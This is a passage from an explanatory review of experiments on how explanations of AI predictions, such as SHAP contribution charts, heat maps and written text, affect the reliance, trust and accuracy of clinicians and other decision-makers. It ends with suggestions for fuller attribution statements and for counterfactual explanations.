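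The result also depends on how often the model is right. Here, the explanation makes clinicians 15 percentage points more likely to take correct advice and 30 points less likely to reject wrong advice. These effects cancel out only because the model is right twice as often as it is wrong. At the same rates, the explanation would add about two correct decisions if the model were right in 25 cases and wrong in 5, and lose about two if it were right in 15 and wrong in 15. An experiment in which the advice is nearly always right will therefore favour any explanation that makes people more likely to follow it. Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equal, although a missed infection may be much worse than an unnecessary test.

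When clinicians estimate a number, such as a patient's risk, researchers often calculate the weight of advice. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, give the formula:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

The weight of advice measures how far a doctor accepts a model's prediction. It is 0 if the doctor ignores the prediction and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. If a doctor first estimates a risk of 10 per cent, the model predicts 30 per cent, and the doctor settles on 20 per cent, the weight is 0.5. The weight doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so it would still be 0.5 if the model's 30 per cent came from a typing error in the patient's record.

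To judge whether the reliance was appropriate, researchers also need the true value. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) compares the clinician's own estimate with the model's. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician relies on the model when its estimate is better than their own, or does not rely on it when its estimate is worse. Ignoring a better estimate is under-reliance, and following a worse one is overreliance. This definition depends on whether the clinician had good reason to follow the model, not on whether the final estimate improved, so a clinician who moves towards a better estimate but goes well past it has still relied on the model appropriately.

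### Experiments with contribution charts

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came in three versions: the result alone, the result with a SHAP explanation, and the result with both SHAP and a clinical interpretation. These were the average scores:

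| Measure | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, senior doctors (faculty) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability (0–100) | 60 | 69 | 73 |

Across all 63 clinicians, the weight of advice rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 with SHAP, and to just over 0.7 when a clinical interpretation was added. Trust and satisfaction also rose at each step. The version with the clinical interpretation still included the SHAP explanation, so the experiment does not show how well the interpretation would work alone.

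The effect also varied by specialty. In emergency departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then 0.83. In surgical departments, it went from 0.48 to 0.50 and then 0.58, which was not a significant change. These groups are small, so the difference between them may be partly due to chance.

The study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, all of which can rise even when the advice is wrong. In the example with 30 cases, these measures would reflect the row for accepted advice but not the row for correct decisions. The clinicians clearly gave more weight to advice that came with reasons. Whether their patients would have benefited depends on how good the advice was and whether the clinicians became more selective or just more willing to follow it.

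In the strep-throat experiment, contributions persuaded people less than performance figures or examples did. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that participants agreed with the Centor checklist 42 per cent of the time. They agreed with the AI model 63 per cent of the time when they saw contributions, about 69 per cent when they saw figures on the model's performance, and 76 per cent when they saw examples. The difference between examples and contributions was statistically significant.

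The paper's title says explainable AI improves accuracy, but the study compared an explained model with a checklist. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a different source of advice. A fairer test would compare the same model's predictions with and without the contributions.

In the Italian COVID-19 experiment, clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions although only half were right, so they must have accepted at least 72 per cent of the wrong ones. In a thesis on the project, Orlowska calls this potential over-reliance. But the experiment had no group that saw only predictions, so Bergomi and colleagues could not show whether the explanations caused the high agreement, or which of the three did.

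Contributions have done better in at least one experiment outside medicine. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) cites a sales forecasting study in which SHAP explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Participants also relied on the model more, although they did not report significantly more trust in it.

### Family doctors and a cancer calculator

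Pálfi and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, background information about the tool. In their experiment, 157 British general practitioners read descriptions of 20 invented patients with symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer. For each patient, they estimated the risk, saw the estimate from QCancer, and could then revise their own. About half had first read how researchers derived QCancer, what its estimates mean and how accurate it is. This information did not explain why a particular patient had a high or low score.

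The doctors' first estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 16.5 percentage points. After seeing QCancer's estimate, the doctors moved theirs an average of 10.2 points closer to it. The average weight of advice was 0.54, but doctors kept their first estimate in 29 per cent of cases and adopted QCancer's completely in 27 per cent.

The background information made almost no difference. Doctors who had read it moved 0.4 points further towards QCancer, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to 1.9. A simpler analysis, which did not adjust for the initial gap between the two estimates, gave 1.4 points, so a small effect is still possible.

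All the advice came from genuine QCancer estimates, and the invented patients had no diagnoses to check answers against. The experiment therefore tested whether doctors accept advice from a validated calculator, not whether they would notice a bad estimate.

A system's overall accuracy may be too general to help with a particular patient. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study of 272 participants, not necessarily clinicians, in which stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but information about its performance on similar past cases did.

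Explanations of individual predictions do not always increase acceptance. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians each estimated the chance of survival for 59 patients, and about half the system's advice came with an explanation. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. The explanations therefore did not appear to make the physicians more compliant, but the weights do not measure whether the physicians became better at choosing which advice to follow.

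### More detail, lower accuracy

Rezaeian and colleagues measured the accuracy of 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists or oncologists, in an experiment on breast cancer. The clinicians classified images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with four increasingly detailed versions of an AI system. The system's explanations were probabilities and tumour locations, not percentage contributions. The system had been 81 per cent accurate on the dataset used to develop it.

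| What the system showed | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its classification | 73.6% |
| Classification and the probability of each class | 74.1% |
| The same, with the estimated location of the tumour | 66.3% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% |

Clinicians did better with any of the four versions of the AI's output than without AI. But adding the tumour's location to the classification lowered their accuracy by about seven percentage points, a statistically significant drop. Their trust did not differ significantly between versions. They rated the most detailed version harder to understand than the simplest, and took longer to decide with it.

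They also agreed less with the most detailed version. This suggests that they rejected some correct advice, perhaps because a badly placed tumour outline made a correct classification look doubtful. The results do not confirm this, because they do not separate rejecting correct advice from accepting wrong advice.

The fixed order of the stages is another problem. Everyone judged ten images at each stage, starting with no help and finishing with the most detailed help, so tiredness or harder images in the later stages could also have lowered accuracy. The experiment is a reasonable argument against assuming that more explanation is better, but weaker evidence that showing a tumour's location does harm.

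### From trust to better estimates

It is uncertain whether explanations increase clinicians' trust, although developers often assume that they do, and that trust will then increase reliance and reliance will improve decisions. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, found ten studies that had measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Trust increased in five studies, did not change significantly in three, and could go up or down depending on the explanation in the other two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. One of the five studies in which trust increased used SHAP to explain predictions of antibiotic resistance, but it did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust.

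Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate from ultrasound images how far each pregnancy had progressed. The participants judged 65 images alone, 65 with a model's estimates, and 65 with both estimates and explanations. The explanations were heat maps and parts of training images that were similar according to the model.

| Measure | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
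|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates clearly helped. Adding explanations produced only one significant change in the table, a small rise in confidence. The further drop in error, from 15.7 to 14.3 days, could easily be due to chance, but ten participants are too few to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a small improvement harder to detect. But explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

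Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent when explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97 to 69. Some participants became more accurate and others less. Those who said the explanations had helped them had generally improved, but neither age nor experience predicted who would improve, so a hospital could not have used either to decide which staff should see explanations.

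On this task, the participants tended to rely on the model too little. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 days for participants using it. When shown explanations, participants under-relied on the model more than twice as often as they over-relied on it. However, they do not normally estimate the length of a pregnancy by eye, so they may rely on a model differently in their usual work.

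### Skin disease: doctors and the public

A much larger pair of experiments shows why researchers should report results separately for right and wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, research that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Participants saw a model's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or a short text written by GPT-4V, an early language model that could analyse images. None of these explanations lists percentage contributions.

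The public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Everyone judged 12 images, and the model was right about ten of them. These are the changes in accuracy after seeing the prediction, in percentage points:

| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
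| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation lowered accuracy the most when the model was wrong, but it had the best overall result because there were five correct predictions for every wrong one. If the model had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, the written explanation would have lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the prediction and confidence alone. The written explanation is the better choice only if the model is right in more than about 58 per cent of cases.

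The physicians had a harder task because they saw only a photograph and had to name the disease themselves. Without the model, their first answer was correct 11.5 per cent of the time, and the model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest (25.8 points) when they saw only the prediction and its confidence, and smallest (17.7 points) when they saw the written explanation.

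*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, reports that clinicians "performed best" with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the written explanation to 4 points better. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that written explanations helped the physicians, and only weak evidence that they did harm. One benefit was that physicians who received explanations had a better sense of which of their own answers were correct.

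Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy hardly fell when the model was wrong. The study had too few relevant cases to show that physicians are resilient whatever explanation they see. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. If they would have got 11.5 per cent of those cases right alone, wrong advice could have spoiled a correct answer in only about 44 cases, divided among four versions of the tool.

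The measure of deference has a similar weakness. The researchers called participants deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the model was wrong. On such a difficult task, a physician could reject the wrong advice, give a different wrong answer and still count as deferential. A more informative comparison, with 320 medical students on the same task, found that more of the students than the physicians were deferential, which fits the idea that experience offers some protection.

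Half the participants saw the model's answer before giving their own. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher in this group than among those who answered first. Asking physicians for their own diagnosis first may therefore reduce overreliance. It also gives researchers the independent answer they need to measure overreliance.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with AI predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. The improvement was unrelated to their experience. The same dermatologists worked under both conditions, so practice could explain some of the improvement if the explanations came second.

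An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found significant increases in clinicians' trust and confidence but not in their accuracy. The AI's explanations closely matched the clinicians' own. This may make them more useful to a dermatologist than an ordinary heat map, which shows which parts of an image influenced the prediction but not which features the model detected there.

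### Chest X-rays and wrong advice

Rosenbacke and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Some participants saw marks on the X-ray that explained the AI's advice. The marks significantly improved accuracy among the non-radiologists but not the radiologists, and had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence. The title of Gaube and colleagues' paper specifies that the advice was correct, so the non-radiologists could have become more accurate by following the advice more often.

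In a later experiment, published in 2024, each of 220 American physicians saw six X-rays with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The explanation was either a box around the suspicious area or a typical example of the disease for comparison.

| Physicians' accuracy | Box around the area | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians made more correct diagnoses with the boxes than with the other explanation when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, and only about a quarter of the diagnoses were right with either. Physicians also accepted advice with a box more readily and after less thought, whether or not it was correct. Radiologists had created both the advice and the explanations to imitate a good AI system. Nobody saw advice without an explanation, so the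 experiment cannot show whether either format is better than no explanation.

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with the help of AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and adding heat maps to explain the predictions did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. Explanations may even increase the harm from incorrect predictions. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant selection in which clinicians made worse treatment decisions when they saw explanations of incorrect predictions.

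### What each experiment measured

Results for acceptance, trust and accuracy answer different questions, and the experiments with contribution charts mostly measured acceptance.

| Study | Sample | Explanation | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* | 63 surgeons and physicians | SHAP, with or without a clinical interpretation | Acceptance and trust | Both rose, most with the clinical interpretation |
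| *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* | 121 participants | Contributions, examples or performance figures | Acceptance | Lower with contributions than with examples |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 clinicians | SHAP, decision tree and Bayesian network together | Acceptance | 86%, although half the predictions were wrong |
| Pálfi and colleagues | 157 general practitioners | Background information about the tool | Acceptance | No significant effect |
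| *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* | 32 physicians | Explanation of survival estimates | Acceptance | Weight of advice 0.35 without, 0.31 with |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 clinicians | Probabilities and tumour location | Accuracy and trust | Accuracy fell when location was added; trust did not change significantly |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Similar image parts and heat maps | Accuracy, trust and appropriate reliance | No significant change |
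| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | Heat map, similar images or text | Accuracy | No explanation significantly better than the prediction alone |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 members of the public | Heat map, similar images or text | Accuracy | Text gave the largest gain when the model was right and the largest loss when it was wrong |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists | Explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's | Accuracy | Higher than with predictions alone |
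| Chest X-ray experiment (2024) | 220 physicians | Box or typical example | Accuracy | Box better when advice was correct; no significant difference when it was wrong |

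## Why can explanations raise confidence without improving decisions?

To find out whether explanations raise confidence without raising accuracy, researchers have to measure both. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did so when they compared eight Shapley definitions, and they also included cases with no explanation.

### Confidence and accuracy in fraud review

The 37 participants made 3,735 decisions. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but 25 already knew about Shapley explanations. The cases came from five datasets, on card fraud, two kinds of lending, income and health risks in pregnancy. For each case, the screen showed the inputs and a model's risk score. Except in the control cases, it also showed a bar chart of the four largest contributions, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as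 weak, moderate or strong. All the charts had the same layout, so they differed only in how the software calculated the contributions.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means that an explanation made no difference compared with having none. If half the decisions would get a "strong" confidence rating without a chart, a ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 61 per cent. Clarity ratings are compared with the average for all the explanations.

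| Definition | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Fixed baseline, averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Search counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

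No definition changed accuracy significantly. Confidence rose most with the conditional version, the search counterfactual and the baseline of averages. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong, because the uniform version barely changed confidence.

The experiment found no improvement in accuracy, but it could have missed a useful one. For the conditional version, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio from about 0.68 to 1.44. If participants were right 80 per cent of the time without a chart, their accuracy with one could be between 73 and 85 per cent.

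Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. They don't report how often participants followed a wrong score, but one result supports the concern. A given increase in the gap between the model's score and the true value cut the odds of a correct decision by 81 per cent, but the odds of a higher confidence rating by only 20 per cent. Participants felt nearly as sure when the model was wrong, although some of those cases may simply have been hard.

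The researchers also calculated technical quality scores for the explanations. One common test removes the top-ranked inputs and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The baseline of zeros did best on this test, yet participants found it the least clear. Overall, better scores did not go with greater clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated the credit in a few inputs. This seems to contradict the common advice to keep explanations short, but the experiment did not test whether people prefer fewer bars, because every chart had four.

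A fraud reviewer, like a doctor reading a hospital risk score, looks at a table of inputs, a score and perhaps a chart, and has to decide quickly. But the doctor can also examine the patient, and a farmer can walk out to the field. The participants had little knowledge of their own to add. Depending on the dataset, only 10 to 38 per cent of them said they knew the subject.

### Small gains across many experiments

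*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to an AI's predictions improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of 0.9 points.

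Even that estimate may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and no longer significant, in those with a low risk. Attributions had an average effect of 0.11, which did not differ significantly from the effects of similar cases or counterfactual explanations. AI predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

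A small average effect can hide larger gains and losses that cancel out. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that whether a form of support helps people judge when to rely on an AI depends strongly on the task.

### What can an explanation add?

There is a mathematical reason to expect modest gains. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who knows how every combination of facts relates to the outcome and always makes the best choice. If X is the inputs, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, and R is how well this person does on average, then

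R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The software calculates the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, so the explanation adds no evidence about the patient or field. A SHAP chart rearranges information that an ideal decision-maker already has.

By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has all the inputs. Forecasts are still useful because real people can't work them out from a table of readings. The theorem likewise allows explanations to be useful, but only by making up for something the reader has failed to notice or work out.

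Explanations might direct the reader's attention. A doctor with 40 test results and five minutes may benefit from seeing the three that matter most, but also has to allow for how the software chose them. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, distinguish "sophisticated" readers, who take the selection rule into account, from "naive" ones, who consider only the highlighted facts. If the software always highlights the three most worrying results, a naive doctor would overestimate the risk, because even a fairly healthy patient has three results that are worse than the rest.

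An explanation can also help people use knowledge the model lacks. Suppose two farms each get a forecast of 2.0 tonnes per hectare from the same additive model. Each farmer knows that the farm's rain gauge was broken and that rainfall was about average, but hasn't seen what the gauge recorded.

| Tonnes per hectare | Farm A | Farm B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Contribution of rainfall | −0.9 | −0.1 |
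| Contribution of nitrogen | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Forecast | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Forecast with average rainfall | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Farmer A sees from the chart that the low forecast is due almost entirely to the false rainfall reading, and discounts it. Farmer B sees that rainfall hardly affects the forecast and leaves it roughly unchanged. Without the chart, the farmers would know that something was wrong but not how much difference it made. If they thought both situations equally likely, their best guess would be 2.5 tonnes, which is off by 0.4 tonnes on either farm.

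The chart contains no information beyond the gauge readings and the model's formula, so the example is consistent with the theorem. But it saves the farmers from obtaining the readings and running the model again. A chart of the model's global importance scores would not help, because it would be the same for both farms.

Correcting the forecast like this works because the model is additive and average rainfall contributes zero. It would not work for the hospital model described earlier, because that model's inputs interact, so subtracting lactate's contribution does not give the risk for a normal lactate reading.

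The chart also helps only if the farmer knows about the gauge. Otherwise, it could make the bad forecast more convincing, as in the earlier example of the broken soil-moisture sensor.

An experiment on forecasting demand for 20 products supports the idea that people need help to combine their own knowledge with a model's. According to *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants tended to blend their own forecast with the algorithm's, when they should have adjusted the algorithm's only for facts it didn't have. This increased their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced errors by 25 per cent, even though the algorithm remained a black box. In a third, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked reduced errors by 34 per cent. Farmers might therefore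 get part of the benefit just from learning that the model uses the rain gauge, without seeing any percentages.

Guo and colleagues also used their method to estimate how much different explanations could contribute to the decision whether to do a biopsy. They used hospital records and chest X-rays, and simulated the doctors' decisions from radiology reports. SHAP and LIME explanations carried less information about the disease than similar cases did, and all of them carried much less than the patient's full data, so a doctor would still have to look at the X-ray.

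### Do more correct attributions produce better understanding?

The broken-gauge example assumes that the chart describes the model correctly and that the farmer can use it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much correctness matters, using heat maps designed to resemble attributions.

Two hundred people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at wavy lines on a graph and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The AI labelled a line A if it contained a specific peak and B if it contained a specific valley. Random ups and downs of similar size made that peak or valley hard to find, so a heat map highlighted where to look. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

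Each participant saw heat maps with one of four levels of correctness. In the most correct version, the highlighted region fully overlapped the peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped. The heat maps otherwise looked the same.

| Overlap with the peak or valley | Correct predictions of the AI's answer (50% expected from guessing) |
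|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Lowering correctness from 100 to 70 per cent clearly made people worse at predicting the AI. Lowering it further to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference, probably because most people were already guessing. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, so the experiment can't show whether small improvements in correctness are worth having.

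Even with fully correct heat maps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's answers. The heat maps showed them where to look but not that a peak meant A, much as a long bar for rainfall does not show whether more rain would raise the forecast. Only 12 of the 23 who reached 80 per cent could describe the rule. The others may have learned to use the heat maps without understanding the AI, or may have found the rule hard to put into words.

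People were poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct heat maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 per cent correctness, 40 per cent still agreed, and at 55 per cent correctness, 37 per cent did, although both groups did little better than guessing. People's ratings were related to their actual performance only when the heat maps were fully correct.

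The study used an artificial task so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Doctors and farmers have relevant knowledge, which might help them notice a bad explanation or might let them imagine a sensible reason for it. Every participant also saw a heat map, so the study does not show whether a poor heat map is worse than none.

### Why do people accept wrong advice?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why explanations fail to prevent overreliance. People may judge an explanation by whether it sounds plausible, find it too much effort to check, or take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. All three could be true of the same person, but they lead to different expectations about which explanations will do harm.

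If explanations persuade people by being plausible, people should accept a wrong one when it fits their beliefs. This account fits the German cardiologists who liked the SHAP chart because it matched their first guess, and the food-sector professionals who trusted price forecasts that agreed with their own. Baer and colleagues found that people can feel they understand an AI from a wrong explanation that looks just like a right one. They also cite a bird-identification experiment in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts, so knowing the subject may offer some protection. But none of these studies compared equally correct explanations that differed only in plausibility, which would be a more direct test.

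The evidence about effort is stronger because Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied effort directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

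The highlighted path reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized ones. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze alone. When the researchers described the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), checking became tedious and the benefit disappeared. When they coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, although only 15 people saw this version. Participants also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

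People don't necessarily like having to check an AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers made participants think harder, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Participants performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least. The extra thinking reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct advice.

An experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed gives some support to the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about a review. They may have made the AI look more credible, which would improve accuracy because people are bad at this task without help. They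 may also just have made people read more carefully.

Other results count against this account. In the maze experiments, people followed wrong advice no more often with the tedious written directions than with the AI's answer alone. In the fraud experiment, every explanation had the same layout, yet the odds ratio for confidence ranged from 1.02 to 1.58. If people were responding only to the presence of a chart, all the definitions should have raised their confidence by about the same amount.

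Effort therefore has the best experimental support, but the experiments used mazes, where anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. Contribution charts for crops and patients usually have no such visible sign of error, so a doctor can study one carefully and still miss a mistake. More effort would help only if the doctor had something to compare the chart with, such as a repeat blood test. The farmer with the broken gauge can compare the chart with what they know about the gauge.

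Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation that does not let people verify a prediction can still help by showing them when to rely on other information, for example if it indicates that the model is unreliable in a certain kind of case. A SHAP chart does not show this by itself, but people might learn to recognise such cases if they found out afterwards which predictions were wrong.

Most experiments give them no chance to learn. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 74 studies found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the same studies and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. These are the results for people who saw explanations,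 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone:

| | Difference in performance (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The result with feedback is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback within a single experiment, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. A lack of feedback is still a plausible explanation for some of the disappointing results. Feedback is hard to get in farming and medicine. A farmer can compare a yield forecast with only one harvest a year. If a doctor treats a high-risk patient and the patient recovers, the doctor can't tell whether the treatment worked or the warning was wrong.

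## What should accompany or replace a percentage?

Farmers and doctors often don't find out which predictions were wrong, but developers can tell them how often similar predictions have been wrong. A percentage alone leaves out this error rate and most of the other information a reader needs to interpret it.

### Two statements rewritten

Take the wheat field with a forecast of 2,500 kilograms per hectare, in a district where the average forecast is 3,000. An app might show the farmer this:

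> Rainfall accounts for 40 per cent of the prediction.

A fuller version, with invented figures for the rain and the errors, could be:

> The model forecasts 2,500 kilograms of wheat per hectare for your field, 500 below its average forecast for the district. It attributes 200 of those 500 kilograms (40 per cent) to low rainfall. Your gauge has recorded 90 millimetres since sowing, compared with a district average of 140. When we retrained the model, rain's part of the gap ranged from 120 to 290 kilograms. Eight out of ten past forecasts for similar fields were within 400 kilograms of the harvest. The 200 kilograms are not an estimate of what irrigation would add.

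The 40 per cent is now clearly a share of the 500-kilogram gap, so the farmer won't mistake it for a share of the harvest or of the variation between fields. The baseline is the district average. A farmer could ask for the field's own past as the baseline instead, and rain's contribution might then change sign. The word "low" and the comparison with the district show the direction of rain's contribution. Once that contribution is in kilograms, the percentage adds nothing and the developer could delete it.

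The gauge reading is the fact the farmer can most easily check, though it is not part of the attribution. If the gauge is broken, the farmer can now see how much of the low forecast depends on it.

The statement needs two figures for uncertainty. One shows how much the part of the gap attributed to rain changes when the model is retrained, and the other shows how far its past forecasts were from the actual harvest. Both are needed because a model could attribute 200 kilograms to rain after every retraining and still miss the harvest by a tonne.

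The last sentence is there because a farmer with a pump will think of irrigating. An estimate of what irrigation would add has to come from a field trial or a causal analysis. If the developer has such an estimate, it belongs here.

For the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, the bare version is "Lactate accounts for 57 per cent of the risk." With an invented time limit and record of past patients, it could become:

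> The model estimates a 45 per cent risk that this patient will get worse within 24 hours, compared with 10 per cent for a patient with normal lactate and blood pressure. It attributes 20 of the 35 extra percentage points to high lactate and 15 to low blood pressure, but more than half of the 35 points arise only because both readings are abnormal. Of the last 200 patients with predictions between 40 and 50 per cent, 84 got worse. High lactate is a reason to look for a cause, such as poor circulation, but the model does not show whether lowering it would help.

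The baseline here is a patient with normal readings, not the average patient on the ward. Without the remark about both readings, a doctor could expect the prediction to fall by 20 points if lactate were normal, when it would fall by 30.

The prediction is a probability, so a single outcome cannot prove it wrong. A hospital can only check it against the outcomes of a group. Of the 200 patients, 42 per cent got worse, which is close to the prediction, although that figure could vary by about 7 points either way by chance alone.

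The warning about treatment is needed because a factor's contribution to a prediction doesn't show what caused that factor. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on causality in healthcare, gives the example of a patient whom an AI system flags as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Low blood pressure is the leading factor, and a doctor may well conclude that sepsis caused it. That could be true, but the contribution would be the same if the cause were a medicine that the model had no record of.

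*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly recommends that explanations include the evidence behind an output, its uncertainty, its limitations and its relevance to the immediate decision. It also recommends that explanations for patients clearly distinguish the algorithm's estimate from the clinician's final recommendation.

Longer statements take more time to read and, like the clinical interpretations in the experiment on blood products, may make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. Developers should therefore test a rewritten statement with some wrong predictions before using it.

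### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different prediction. Suppose the hospital's alert goes off above a risk of 40 per cent. A counterfactual for this patient is "There would have been no alert if lactate had been normal", because the predicted risk would then have been 15 per cent. The reader could not work this out from lactate's contribution of 20 points. Anyone with access to the model can check the counterfactual by rerunning it with a normal lactate value.

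However, it is just as correct to say "There would have been no alert if blood pressure had been normal." Software often looks for a small change that would alter the prediction, and a slight difference between two patients can affect which change it finds. A nurse might therefore read about lactate for one patient and blood pressure for another who is almost identical.

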